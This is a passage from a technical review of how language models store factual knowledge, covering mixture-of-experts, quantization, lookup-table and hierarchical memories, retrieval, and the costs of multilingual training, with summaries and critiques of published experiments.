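A fact can be stored in an expert that is usually idle, because the model needs the fact only when its subject comes up, and the router can then send the token to that expert. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Mixture of Parrots* how much this reduces the number of active parameters. Suppose a model has to memorize a yes-or-no label for each of n random sequences. A dense model needs roughly n parameters and uses them all every time. With K experts, each expert memorizes only about n/K labels. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a model of width m can do this with about n + Km parameters in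 total, of which about n/K + Km are active. With a billion labels, a width of 1,000 and 1,000 experts, that is about a billion parameters in total and 2 million active.

Researchers trained models on made-up phone books of 100,000 to 3 million entries, each with a five-letter name and an eight-digit number. They defined a model's capacity as the largest book for which it could recall at least 90 percent of the numbers exactly. Capacity rose with total parameters, even when a model used only two of its 64 experts for each token. One model with 42 million active parameters had a higher capacity than a dense model with ten times as many parameters.

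Extra experts helped little on a reasoning task, finding the shortest route between two points in a network of 50, where accuracy instead followed the active parameter count. The same difference between recall and reasoning appeared in models that Jelassi and colleagues trained on about 65 billion tokens of real text. Sparse and dense models with equal total parameters scored about the same on questions about the world, such as those in TriviaQA, but the sparse models did worse on commonsense and mathematics. The training text included the practice questions that come with the tests, so the models may have recalled some answers from those questions and not from Wikipedia.

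Parameters that are idle for a given token can still help with reasoning. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a dense model with 4.1 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 26.7 billion on the same 262 billion tokens, with both using 3.8 billion parameters per token. The extra experts raised the score on TriviaQA from 33.0 to 48.8 percent, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 35.5 to 58.4 percent. Experts are a poorer substitute for width in reasoning than in recall, but they still improve reasoning considerably.

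### Total and active size in released models

Results from released models agree, but much less clearly. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models that Li tested on obscure facts, total parameters account for 67 percent of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41 percent. The two counts tend to rise together, so neither figure isolates the effect of one. Other differences between developers also complicate the comparison. Li excluded from the fit the models that refuse most often and those that later training seems to have damaged, but some scores are still far from the fit. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion total parameters but scores like a model with 18 billion. Li suspects that its training made it decline too many questions. Scout also happens to use 17 billion parameters per token, so looking at this model alone would suggest that only active parameters count.

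Scores can also change a lot while the weights stay the same, as DeepSeek's V4-Pro showed when it reasoned before answering. The difference between 67 and 41 percent is suggestive at best, given errors of that size and a sample of 41 models. It is worth taking seriously mainly because it is consistent with the controlled experiments.

The scholarly-reference results of Smith and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much an idle parameter contributes. When their 28 dense and sparse models are plotted by total parameters, they fall along one line (R² of 0.71, against 0.79 for the dense models alone), but the sparse models score lower than the formula for dense ones predicts. By that formula, a dense model would need about 1.3 trillion parameters to match V4-Pro's score on climate change and 700 billion to match its score on rural school dropout. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, or between 1.3 and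 2.3 times as many. This is close to the ratio in the biography experiment, though V4-Pro is far larger than the dense models behind the formula.

### Fewer bits per parameter

A parameter stored in 8 bits can take 256 values, and one stored in 4 bits can take 16. Allen-Zhu and Li quantized their trained biography models with a standard rounding method, GPTQ. At 8 bits the models lost almost no capacity, even those already storing 2 bits of fact per parameter. At 4 bits, capacity dropped to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

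The loss matters most where memory is fixed, as on a phone. At these capacities, a gigabyte holds:

| Precision | Parameters per gigabyte | Bits of fact per parameter | Bits of fact per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 0.5 billion | 2 | 1.0 billion |
| 8 bits | 1 billion | 2 | 2.0 billion |
| 4 bits | 2 billion | 0.7 | 1.4 billion |

By this estimate, a phone maker who wanted a model to store as many facts as possible would choose an 8-bit model over a 4-bit model with twice the parameters. The 4-bit model would be the better choice if each of its parameters kept more than half the facts it could store at 8 bits.

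Real models seem to keep far more than half of their factual knowledge after quantization. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 9,696 questions about 26 kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or a person's mother. It tested each model unquantized and in versions that others had quantized by three common methods.

| Model | Unquantized | 8 bits | 4 bits |
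|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.3% | 63.0–63.2% | 60.1–60.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.1% | 73.0–73.1% | 70.3–70.6%, and 25.2% with GPTQ |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.6% | 77.0% | 71.8–72.2% |

(The table leaves out a Llama 3 version that scored 71.4 percent, because the paper labels it 4-bit in one place and 8-bit in another.)

Apart from the one collapse, 4-bit storage reduced the models' right answers by 3 to 8 percent, whereas it reduced the biography models' capacity by about two thirds. The collapse seems to be a fault in one run, because two other 4-bit versions of the same model lost less than 3 points, and the version that collapsed scored almost normally on a second set of questions.

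Two differences probably explain most of the gap between 8 percent and two thirds. The biography models were storing as much as they could, so every parameter had to be accurate, whereas ordinary models seem to store much less than they could. The ordinary models were also asked easier questions. Qwen2.5 7B named every capital correctly at every precision, so those questions were too easy to reveal a loss. When asked to name people's mothers, the unquantized model was right only 39 percent of the time and the 4-bit versions 32 to 34 percent, a loss of 13 to 18 percent of the correct answers. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in general, with larger drops where the original model was far from perfect. Rounding adds a little noise to every weight, which is most likely to make a model lose the facts it could only just recall. A test of very obscure facts might therefore show a larger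 loss.

Their figures hardly support their further conclusion that quantization hurts the smaller models in a family more. Excluding the collapse, the 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5 lost 2.5 to 3.2 points at 7 billion parameters and 2.5 to 2.8 at 14 billion. The second set of questions, which required the models to combine two facts, also can't show whether reasoning suffers more than recall. Two quantized versions of Llama 3 scored more than four times as high on it as the original did, so something other than precision must have affected the result.

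All of these models were trained at higher precision and rounded afterwards. Allen-Zhu and Li suspect that good 4-bit models need to be trained with rounding applied, so that the other weights can adjust to it. They measured 0.7 bits per parameter using one rounding method, so 4-bit parameters may be able to store more.

### Lookup tables

Adding storage to a model, and as little else as possible, is a direct way to test whether storage is what small models lack. The idea is not new. In *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019), researchers at Facebook attached a large set of trainable keys and values to a transformer. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) describes the operation in its simplest form. Given a vector q, the layer finds the few keys kᵢ that match it best and returns a mix of their values:

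y = Σ sᵢ vᵢ, where the weights sᵢ come from the scores kᵢ · q and add up to 1.

This resembles the feed-forward formula, except that only the selected keys and values take part, so the layer can have millions of them without much extra computing. Searching every key would be slow, so product keys are each built from two halves. Two lists of 1,000 half-keys define a million keys, and the search needs only 2,000 comparisons. In the 2019 work, a 12-layer transformer with one such memory outperformed a 24-layer one and ran twice as fast.

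DeepSeek's version, called Engram, finds its vectors without searching. At each position it takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capital letters. A hash function, which is a fixed calculation with no learned parameters, turns each short sequence into a row number in a table of trainable vectors. Two different sequences can get the same row number, so Engram uses eight different functions, each with its own table, to make a clash in all eight unlikely. The model joins the vectors it finds and multiplies them by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well they fit the current context. It then adds the result to the vector at that position.

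An ordinary model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" needs about six layers to identify first the country, then the title, then the person. A table can supply much of that information in one step, which is the motive for adding one.

Cheng and colleagues compared the 26.7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with two versions that had tables. The first version moved 5.7 billion parameters from the experts into a table, so the total stayed the same. The second had the same experts as the first version but a larger table of 18.5 billion parameters. All three models used the same number of parameters per token.

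| Test | Experts only (26.7 billion) | With a table (26.7 billion) | With a larger table (39.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (many obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

Moving parameters into the table added 5 points on BBH, a reasoning test, but only 1.9 on TriviaQA and almost nothing on PopQA. If the table had provided only storage, the factual tests should have gained most. Cheng and colleagues explain the result by depth. Because the table handles names, the early layers have less to do, and layer 5 of the model with the table resembles about layer 12 of the one without. The larger table is a purer test of storage, since it adds 12.8 billion parameters and removes none. It added 1 to 2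 points on both factual tests, and about as much on BBH and GSM8K.

Engram is therefore weak evidence that extra storage specifically helps with facts. Its tables index short strings of tokens, which suits recognizing a name better than linking a museum to its founding year. The models had also trained on only 262 billion tokens, and Cheng and colleagues think the larger table was still undertrained.

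The experiment does show that a parameter in a table can replace one in an expert. In smaller models with a fixed total, the lowest loss came from moving 20 to 25 percent of the inactive parameters into the table, and models with as much as 60 percent in the table did about as well as those with none. Putting a 100-billion-parameter table in a server's ordinary memory, outside the graphics processor, slowed two dense models by less than 3 percent. Other developers have also adopted learned lookup memories, and *NGM* (2026) lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and LongCat-Flash-Lite among the models that have them.

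### Memory sorted by topic

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) built a memory designed from the start to hold facts. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents by similarity into 16 groups, split each group into 16, and repeated this until they had four levels, with 65,536 groups at the bottom. A group could have its own block of parameters, which widens the model's feed-forward layers when loaded. For each question, the system finds the closest group at each level and loads those groups' blocks. The main model, which they call the anchor, stays in place for every question.

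A block trains only on the related documents in its own group. Every document changes the main model's parameters, but a third-level block's parameters change about 4,000 times less often. This should protect rare facts from the overwriting that makes small models forget them.

Adding parameters and training for longer would help any model a little, so the researchers trained a control block, the same size as the loaded ones, on text from every group. They compared it with the loaded blocks, and the difference comes from what those blocks contain.

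| Main model | Memory bank | Loaded per question | Specific knowledge: general block | Specific knowledge: chosen blocks | Common knowledge: general block | Common knowledge: chosen blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 4.6 billion | 18 million | 35.7% | 40.3% | 47.9% | 48.7% |
| 410 million | 12.7 billion | 50 million | 41.8% | 45.9% | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| 1.4 billion | 21.1 billion | 153 million | 51.3% | 54.9% | 64.4% | 64.5% |

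The chosen blocks added about 4 points on tests of specific knowledge and less than 1 on tests of common knowledge, which mostly involve reading a passage or understanding a sentence. This result fits the capacity explanation much better than the Engram result does. However, the specific-knowledge group includes tests of everyday common sense as well as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and none of the tests measures mathematics or programming.

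The effect was larger on a narrower test, in which Pouransari and colleagues asked models for the atomic numbers of the elements and grouped the elements by how often each appears in the training text. On the rarest group, of about 24 elements, the 1.4-billion-parameter model got 17 percent right without its memory and 83 percent with it. Adding memories to finished models also helped some of them. On all elements, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters rose from 1.7 to 49.2 percent, and Qwen 2.5 with 500 million rose from 53.4 to 90.4 percent. Llama 3.2 1B already scored 96.6 percent and gained nothing.

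Even so, a parameter in the bank contributes much less than one in the model. The 160-million-parameter model with its bank scored 40.3 percent on specific knowledge, slightly below the 40.9 percent of a plain model with 410 million parameters. Adding a bank 29 times the size of the model therefore helped about as much as making the model 2.6 times larger. This is probably because each block trains on little text and the system loads only a few blocks for each question, so it can't use facts filed under other topics.

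Apple's larger on-device model also loads part of its 20 billion parameters once per prompt. The biography and phone-book experiments suggest that a mixture-of-experts model should know nearly as much as a dense model of the same total size, but the routers in those experiments choose experts again for every token. Apple's model could therefore know far fewer facts than its total size suggests.

### Taking parameters away

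Pruning tests the link between parameters and knowledge by removing parameters from a trained model. Allen-Zhu and Li briefly describe removing the last layer from nearly full models trained on biographies. If each of L layers held an equal and separate share of the facts, a model should keep 1 − 1/L of them, or 92 percent with 12 layers. The pruned models could keep far less. This fits the finding that most facts need several layers to work together. Pruning can therefore remove a larger share of a model's facts than of its parameters.

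Switching off the Engram table offers the clearest comparison of facts with another ability. Without the table, the model kept only 29 to 44 percent of its scores on factual tests, but 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension, where the passage contains the answer. Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that the table is the main store of the model's facts goes further than these results support. Keeping 29 percent of the TriviaQA score leaves about 15 percent correct, less than half of what the dense model of 4.1 billion parameters achieved with no table at all. The remaining experts had not lost their own contents. The model had learned to rely on the table to recognize names, and without it probably could not reach facts that its other parameters still held. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the model never trained without the table, and so report only the kinds of test that lost the most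 and the least, which leaves the loss in reasoning unclear.

Removing part of a memory bank sorted by topic isolates particular facts more cleanly. When Pouransari and colleagues blocked the sixteenth of the bank that best matched the question, the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy on atomic numbers dropped from 70 to 20 percent. The rest of the bank could not make up for the loss, so those facts were evidently stored in the blocked part.

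Another way to get a smaller model is distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. Distillation changes what the small model's parameters hold but not how many there are, so the limit on stored facts stays the same. Imitation may bring the model closer to that limit, as rewritten Wikipedia articles did for the 8-billion-parameter model of Lin and colleagues, and it should pass on methods more easily than facts. This last prediction is a deduction from the capacity limit, and confirming it would require measuring how well the small model recalls facts and applies methods before and after distillation.

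### Documents in place of parameters

Retrieval goes further than a memory bank by keeping facts as plain text outside the model, where they take up no parameters. The system searches this text for each question and puts what it finds into the prompt, so the model only needs to read it. If missing facts were a small model's only handicap and the search always found the right passage, retrieval should bring it level with a large model on factual questions.

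Pouransari and colleagues measured how much added memory helps a small model. Without it, their model with 410 million parameters scored 38.5 percent on specific knowledge, and their model with 1.4 billion scored 46.9 percent. Giving the smaller model passages from English Wikipedia raised its score to 41.6 percent, closing 3.1 of the 8.4 points between them, but this needed 1.7 times the computing and a 21-gigabyte store of text. Adding a 25-gigabyte memory bank instead raised the score to 44.5 percent with only a tenth more computing. Using both raised it to 45.7 percent.

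The choice of text mattered a great deal. When the system searched the 70 terabytes of web pages on which the models had trained, the score fell to 38.1 percent. These pages contained far more facts, but Pouransari and colleagues attributed the drop to their low quality. Retrieval also did slight harm where no fact was missing. On common knowledge, the Wikipedia passages lowered the 410-million model's score from 48.6 to 47.3 percent, presumably because irrelevant passages are distracting.

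These figures understate what retrieval can do for facts. Some of the tests measure common sense, which encyclopedia articles don't supply, and the models weren't trained to use retrieved text. Pouransari and colleagues expect a more elaborate system to do better with models trained to follow instructions. Since the nanochat models improved sharply when given a passage known to contain the answer, much of the remaining gap is probably due to retrieval not finding the right passage. Finding it is hardest for obscure subjects with few pages about them.

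## What training on more languages costs a model of fixed size

Training a model on more languages gives it more vocabularies and grammars to store, along with facts that appear mainly in those languages, but unlike adding experts or memory, it doesn't give the model more room. A model of fixed size can therefore do worse in each language as the number of languages rises, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality. The term comes from *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), which introduced XLM-R, a Facebook model trained on 100 languages. Later studies found that general language ability usually suffers only modestly, but few of them tested facts.

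### Transfer and dilution

Conneau and colleagues trained models of the same size on sets of 7 to 100 languages. The models, similar to BERT, learned by filling in hidden words. Every set included the same seven languages, which were used for testing. The test, XNLI, asks whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy rose between 7 and 15 languages, especially in languages with little training text, and then fell in all seven test languages. Average accuracy was 71.8 percent with 7 languages and 67.7 percent with 100.

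Conneau and colleagues explain the rise and fall by two opposing effects. Transfer means that text in one language helps the model with another, for example because their sentence structures are similar. Dilution means that adding languages leaves fewer parameters for each. To check that size was the problem, they widened the model from 768 numbers per token to 960 for 30 languages and 1,152 for 100. The wider 30-language model matched the 7-language one, but the 100-language model still lagged, which they attributed to its vocabulary.

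Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, studied which languages benefit from multilingual training and which are harmed by it. They trained more than 10,000 small models, covering 252 languages. For each target language, they kept the amount of text in that language constant, added text in ten others, and worked out how much extra text in the target language would have had the same effect. For a language with only 1 million tokens, adding 100 million tokens in similar languages had the same effect as adding up to 33 percent more text in the language itself. For a language with 1 billion tokens, adding another billion in other languages was harmful. In the largest models, with about 46 million parameters, it did as much harm as deleting 63 percent of the target language's text. In the smallest, with about 9 million, it did as much harm as deleting 88 percent.

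The rise in loss is smaller than these percentages suggest. A model with so few parameters gains little from its last few hundred million tokens, so even a slight rise in loss is equivalent to training on much less text. This effect is stronger in smaller models, which may explain part of the difference between 63 and 88 percent. The direction of the result is still clear, and it agrees with the XNLI results that extra languages help when text is scarce but hurt when the model has too few parameters.

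### A law for the number of languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, put these effects into a formula. They carried out 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and text in more than 400 languages. The loss in any one language, they found, roughly follows

L = L∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens per language. With one language, this is the formula for loss that Huang and colleagues used, with L∞ for the unavoidable loss. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and a positive φ makes it grow as languages are added. The third is the loss from having too little text, and a negative ψ makes it shrink, because each language benefits from text in the others.

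The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. If a developer quadruples the number of languages but keeps the parameter count and the amount of text per language the same, the size term is multiplied by 4^0.11, or about 1.16, and the text term by 4^(−0.04), or about 0.95.

To keep the loss where it was, the developer can hold each term at its old value. The size term stays constant if N grows by a factor of 4^(φ/α), which Longpre and colleagues put at 1.4. The text term stays constant if D changes by a factor of 4^(ψ/β), or about 0.68, so each language needs 32 percent less text than before. The total still rises, to 4 × 0.685 = 2.74 times the original amount. Since the cost of training is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, it goes up by 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.8 times. The same exponents give the following for larger expansions:

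| Number of languages | Parameters | Total text | Text per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as many | × 1.4 | × 2.7 | × 0.68 |
| 10 times as many | × 1.7 | × 5.3 | × 0.53 |
| 100 times as many | × 3.1 | × 28 | × 0.28 |

Four times as many languages need only 1.4 times the parameters, which implies that most of what lowers the loss in one language also lowers it in others. If languages shared nothing, they would need four times the parameters.

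The penalty also shrinks as models grow. Longpre and colleagues compared multilingual models with monolingual ones of the same size trained on the same total number of tokens. The gap in loss widened with more languages and narrowed with more parameters or more text, with parameters having the larger effect. In the formula, the extra loss from dilution is A(K^φ − 1)/N^α. The published figures imply that α is about 0.45, so a model ten times larger has about 35 percent of the penalty.

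The law assumes that every language gets the same amount of text and that the model never sees a text twice. Real training sets are very uneven, and many languages have so little text that developers must repeat it. The law is also an average, and some pairs of languages help each other far more than others do. To measure this, Longpre and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on two languages in equal parts. They counted how many tokens each model needed to match one trained on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone. If the second language neither helps nor hurts, the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, and the pair has a language transfer score of 0. A pair that needs only 63 billion scores 0.5, and one that needs 105 billion scores −0.5.

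Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese had positive scores, but the average was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. Relatedness is only part of the explanation. In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models on text that was half Chinese. One had 49.5 percent Spanish and 0.5 percent Japanese, and the other had the reverse. The model with more Japanese did better on Chinese because the two languages share much of their written vocabulary, although they belong to different families. In all their experiments, each language still benefited most from its own text.

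### Parameters, text and vocabulary

A model trained on more languages usually has fewer parameters and less training text per language, and a single vocabulary shared by all of them. Studies of the curse of multilinguality often measure these disadvantages together, though their remedies differ. Chang and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of having fewer parameters per language, because they kept the target-language text and its tokenization the same.

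In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 30 languages and varied the share of English. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, loss in the other languages was stable until English made up about 40 percent of the text, and then it rose. When they kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English, loss in those languages hardly changed, even with English at 60 percent. The rise in the first case therefore came mostly from having less text in the other languages.

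A shared multilingual vocabulary takes up the largest share of parameters in small models. Covering 100 languages takes many tokens, and each adds a row to the embedding table. XLM-R has a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens. In its smaller version, which has a width of 768 and 270 million parameters, the table takes up 192 million parameters, or 71 percent of the total. Ordinary models can't store most of their facts in this table, so those parameters add little to factual capacity.

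A small vocabulary also has a drawback, because it splits words into more pieces. Conneau and colleagues enlarged the vocabulary of a 100-language model from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and narrowed the rest of the network to keep the total size constant. Accuracy on XNLI still rose by 2.8 percent. Longpre and colleagues found that even a model trained on a single language needed more computation to reach the same loss if it used a multilingual vocabulary, and the increase was largest for English.

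*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (Rahbar, September 2026) shows how hard the costs are to separate. Rahbar trained a model of 1.49 million parameters to correct informal spellings, such as "tmrw" for "tomorrow", in one to twelve languages. A score of 1 means perfect correction, and 0 means no improvement on leaving the text alone. Averaged over the ten languages that the model could handle, the score peaked at 0.316 with two languages and fell 40 percent to 0.191 with twelve. Rahbar then ran a control experiment that kept the total amount of training text the same for any number of languages. The decline grew to 52 percent.

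Rahbar concludes that the languages compete for one model of fixed size and that the amount of data doesn't explain the drop. The total amount doesn't, but with the total fixed, each of twelve languages gets about a twelfth of the text, so part of the steeper fall comes from having less text in each. The first version of the experiment has a similar problem, because training stopped after at most 8,000 steps of 256 tokens. That was enough for about 58 passes through the English data alone but only about seven through all twelve data sets together. Rahbar acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of parameters, exposure and interference. The model only corrects spelling, so the result is at most indirect evidence about facts.

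### Cases where extra languages cost little

In another experiment, Foroutan and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on English and 25 to 400 other languages. The training data for each model contained 40 billion tokens of English and 60 billion of other languages. With the other languages in their natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 of them. When the researchers evened out the proportions, which gave rare languages more text, the loss rose from 2.675 with 25 languages to 2.707 with 400. They attribute this small rise to the poor quality of much of the text in rare languages.

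The number of languages therefore seems to matter little in itself. The experiment can't show the effect of the first 25, because it has no English-only model for comparison. When the languages were sampled in their natural proportions, the 375 added ones also made up only about 5 billion of the 60 billion non-English tokens, so they added little competition for parameters.

A proof from August 2026 suggests that a model of fixed size could in principle lose very little by training on more languages. In *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked how many dimensions a model needs to represent every concept in every language as a separate vector. They required each language to preserve the same pattern of similarity between concepts, so that "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark" in German as well as in English.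 They also required translations of one concept to lie closer together than different concepts do.

Their construction uses one vector for each concept, shared by all languages, and attaches a short vector that marks the language. The markers only have to be far enough apart to be distinguished. The number of markers that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the number of extra dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Thirty extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages, and a model may be several thousand dimensions wide.

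The proof assumes that all languages share one set of concepts, and Bafna and colleagues note that concepts specific to one language would need extra room. The proof also covers only the representation of concepts, not the storage of facts about them. If only Persian texts mention when a certain village was founded, storing the date takes about 9 bits, however well the model aligns its languages. Training also may not find the ideal arrangement. Bafna and colleagues trained small models on up to 100 languages under eight different conditions. The arrangement got worse in four of them but not in the other four, where the tested languages generally kept plenty of text.

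Extra languages also do little harm when a pretrained model is later trained on example tasks. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) trained five such models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems or requests to software tools. Across 220 runs, they used the same examples translated into up to ten languages. Adding a second language to English typically improved even the English scores, by a median of 3.4 points in mathematics and 0.9 points in tool use. Only the smallest model lost anything from further languages. Its tool-use scores rose until the training mix had four or five languages, then declined slightly, while its mathematics scores showed no such decline.

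This test measures skills, and its design favors sharing them across languages. Each added language brought translations of the same problems, so the only new thing the models had to learn was how to solve them in different words. The models had also seen many languages in pretraining.

### Why a small rise in loss can hide lost facts

Almost all of these studies measured either loss or skill at a task. Languages share much of their sentence structure, and a method for solving arithmetic problems works in all of them, so the same parameters can serve many languages. Facts need additional capacity if the text in each language contains different ones, or if the model stores a separate copy of a fact for each language. If languages shared no stored facts, four times as many languages would need four times the capacity for facts, compared with a factor of 1.4 based on average loss.

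A model can get much worse at recalling facts with little change in its average loss, because few tokens depend on facts. In the experiment with 400 languages in evened-out proportions, the English loss rose by 0.032. If that rise were spread evenly over all tokens, the model would give each correct token about 3 percent less probability than before, too small a drop to notice. If instead one token in twenty depended on a remembered fact and the whole rise fell on those tokens, the loss on each would rise by 0.64 and the probability of the right answer would drop by almost half. Foroutan and colleagues did not report the loss on such tokens separately, so their result is compatible with either case.

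The models' benchmark scores also don't show whether adding languages displaces knowledge. The benchmark closest to a knowledge test is MMMLU, a multilingual version of the MMLU exam. Models trained on languages in their natural proportions scored about 31 percent on its English questions, regardless of the number of languages. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the models had little knowledge for the extra languages to displace.

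### Matched models tested on facts

A direct test compares models of the same size trained on different languages, using questions that depend on remembered facts. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on English, on French, or on equal parts of both. On six English tests of general knowledge and common sense, the bilingual model scored 53.5 percent and the English model 56.3 percent. On MMLU in English, they scored 29.3 and 29.7 percent, again too close to guessing to reveal much.

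Seto and colleagues traced much of the gap to the quality of the text. When they trained the models on high-quality English text and its French translation, the bilingual model was 2 to 2.5 percentage points behind the monolingual one after 30,000 training steps but within 1 point of it after 200,000, so bilingual models seem to need longer training. Translated text is a poor test of competition between facts, because the second language adds no new ones.

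*BabyBabelLM* (2025), a benchmark built around amounts of text that a child might plausibly encounter, reports that small models trained on one language usually did better when English was added, including on BMLAMA, a multilingual test of facts. These models had very little text to learn from, so they probably gained for the same reason as the languages with 1 million tokens in the experiments of Chang and colleagues. Their scores are weak evidence about models that are short of parameters.

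*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 572 million parameters on 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, in both English and Persian. Each model had to pick the right answer from five deliberately similar options. The bilingual model began as the English model, which had trained on 187 billion tokens. It then trained on 60.5 billion tokens of Persian, with 8.3 billion tokens of English and programming code mixed in to limit forgetting.

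| Training text | Facts asked in English | Facts asked in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.2% | 26.0% |
| Persian only | 32.8% | 35.0% |
| English, then Persian | 52.6% | 46.6% |

Adding Persian lowered the model's score on the English questions by 2.6 points, or 13 facts out of 500. In the families of open models tested on unfinished statements, models ten times larger scored 20 to 26 points higher. At that rate, halving a model's size, or giving half of its room for facts to another language, should lower its score by about 6 to 8 points. The actual loss was smaller, perhaps because Persian took up much less than half of the room, because the model was not full, or because the two languages shared some of what they stored. The tests also differed, and multiple-choice questions tend to shrink gaps in scores.

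On the Persian questions, the bilingual model beat the Persian-only model by 11.6 points, although both were trained on the same Persian text. Most of this knowledge came from the Persian text. When Oji and colleagues removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subjects of the questions, the score fell from 46.6 to 32.4 percent. Removing a similar amount of other text made no real difference. Training on English first seems to have made the model better at learning facts from Persian, which doesn't require the facts themselves to transfer from English.

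The study probably understates how many facts a model can lose when a second language is added to its training. It covers only subjects that appear often enough in Persian text for their removal to matter. The globally known subjects, which account for 386 of the 500 facts, also have a median of 196,000 mentions in the English text, and a model short of capacity should drop such facts last. A stricter test would train models of the same size from the start, some on one language and some on several, and then ask them, without answer choices, for facts that the monolingual model only just knows.

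## Whether a fact is stored once or once per language

Pages in dozens of languages give the year the Eiffel Tower opened. A model might store that year once, in a form all its languages can use, or learn it again for each language. Researchers call the second outcome compartmentalization, meaning that the model learns the same content separately for each form it appears in. The more often this happens, the more knowledge a model of fixed size gives up for each added language. The law that Longpre and colleagues fitted predicts average loss, so it cannot show how often compartmentalization happens.

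At 2 bits per parameter, a 9-bit founding year takes up 4.5 parameters if the model stores it once for all languages and 45 if it stores it separately in ten languages. A model with 1 billion parameters that held nothing else would have room for about 222 million founding years in the first case and 22 million in the second. Storing every fact ten times would therefore reduce capacity as much as making the model ten times smaller. In the Pythia and Qwen3 families, a tenfold reduction in size lowers accuracy by 21 to 26 points.

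Most facts appear in only one or a few languages, so no real model should come close to that worst case. But duplicating even a small share of facts can substantially reduce how many different facts a model can store. If a model stores 10% of its facts ten times each and the rest once, it averages 1.9 copies per fact and has room for about half as many different facts as it would without duplicates.

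Sharing a fact across languages also takes up storage, because the model must learn that a name in Japanese and a name in English refer to the same thing. If the spelling gives no clue, picking one subject out of a million takes about 20 bits, more than twice as many as storing a founding year. For a person with 48 bits of attributes, storing them separately in ten languages takes 480 bits, while storing them once with nine links between names takes 228. Sharing therefore saves the most on subjects with many stored facts, or whose names look alike across languages.

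Learning a fact separately in each language also divides its exposures among the copies. A fact that appears ten times in each of ten languages has 100 exposures if they all count toward one stored fact, but only ten per copy if each language stores its own.

### Copies of English with separate vocabularies

Real languages differ in script, grammar and subject matter, so Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, made artificial languages that differ only in their tokens. They started from English web text and a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens, and gave the model several copies of that vocabulary. If "apple" is token 500 in the first copy, it is token 16,884 in the second and 33,268 in the third. At the start of training, nothing in the model connects the copies.

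They split the text evenly among the copies and trained models of six sizes, from 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters, on about 131 billion tokens. That is 6 to 5,000 times the compute-optimal amount, so a shortage of text should not have limited the models for long.

More copies slowed learning and raised the final loss. With eight copies, a model of 41.9 million parameters needed five times as many steps to reach a loss of 4.5 as it did with one. A model of 14.7 million parameters ended at a loss of 3.93 with one copy, 0.15 higher with two and 0.31 higher with four (in natural-logarithm units). A rise of 0.31 means that the model gives the correct token about 27 percent less probability on average. The extra vocabularies also made the models larger, and eight copies raise the smaller model's total from 14.7 million parameters to 73.4 million. All the added parameters are in the tables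 for reading and producing tokens, and they did not make up for the competition in the layers between.

Howe and Wingate tested this by changing what the second copy contained. English or Russian text in the second vocabulary hurt the model's English in the first vocabulary, but random tokens did not. The model seems to use its capacity on text with patterns to learn, regardless of how much of the text is noise.

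The extra loss is avoidable. In one experiment, each token started with the same vector in every copy of the vocabulary, and training could then change the vectors independently. The model learned as fast as one with a single vocabulary and reached the same loss. In another, the researchers trained an ordinary model, duplicated its vocabulary tables and continued training for another 2 percent of the original steps, which returned every copy to the original loss. These experiments show that a shared solution exists, but ordinary training from random values did not find it in a million steps.

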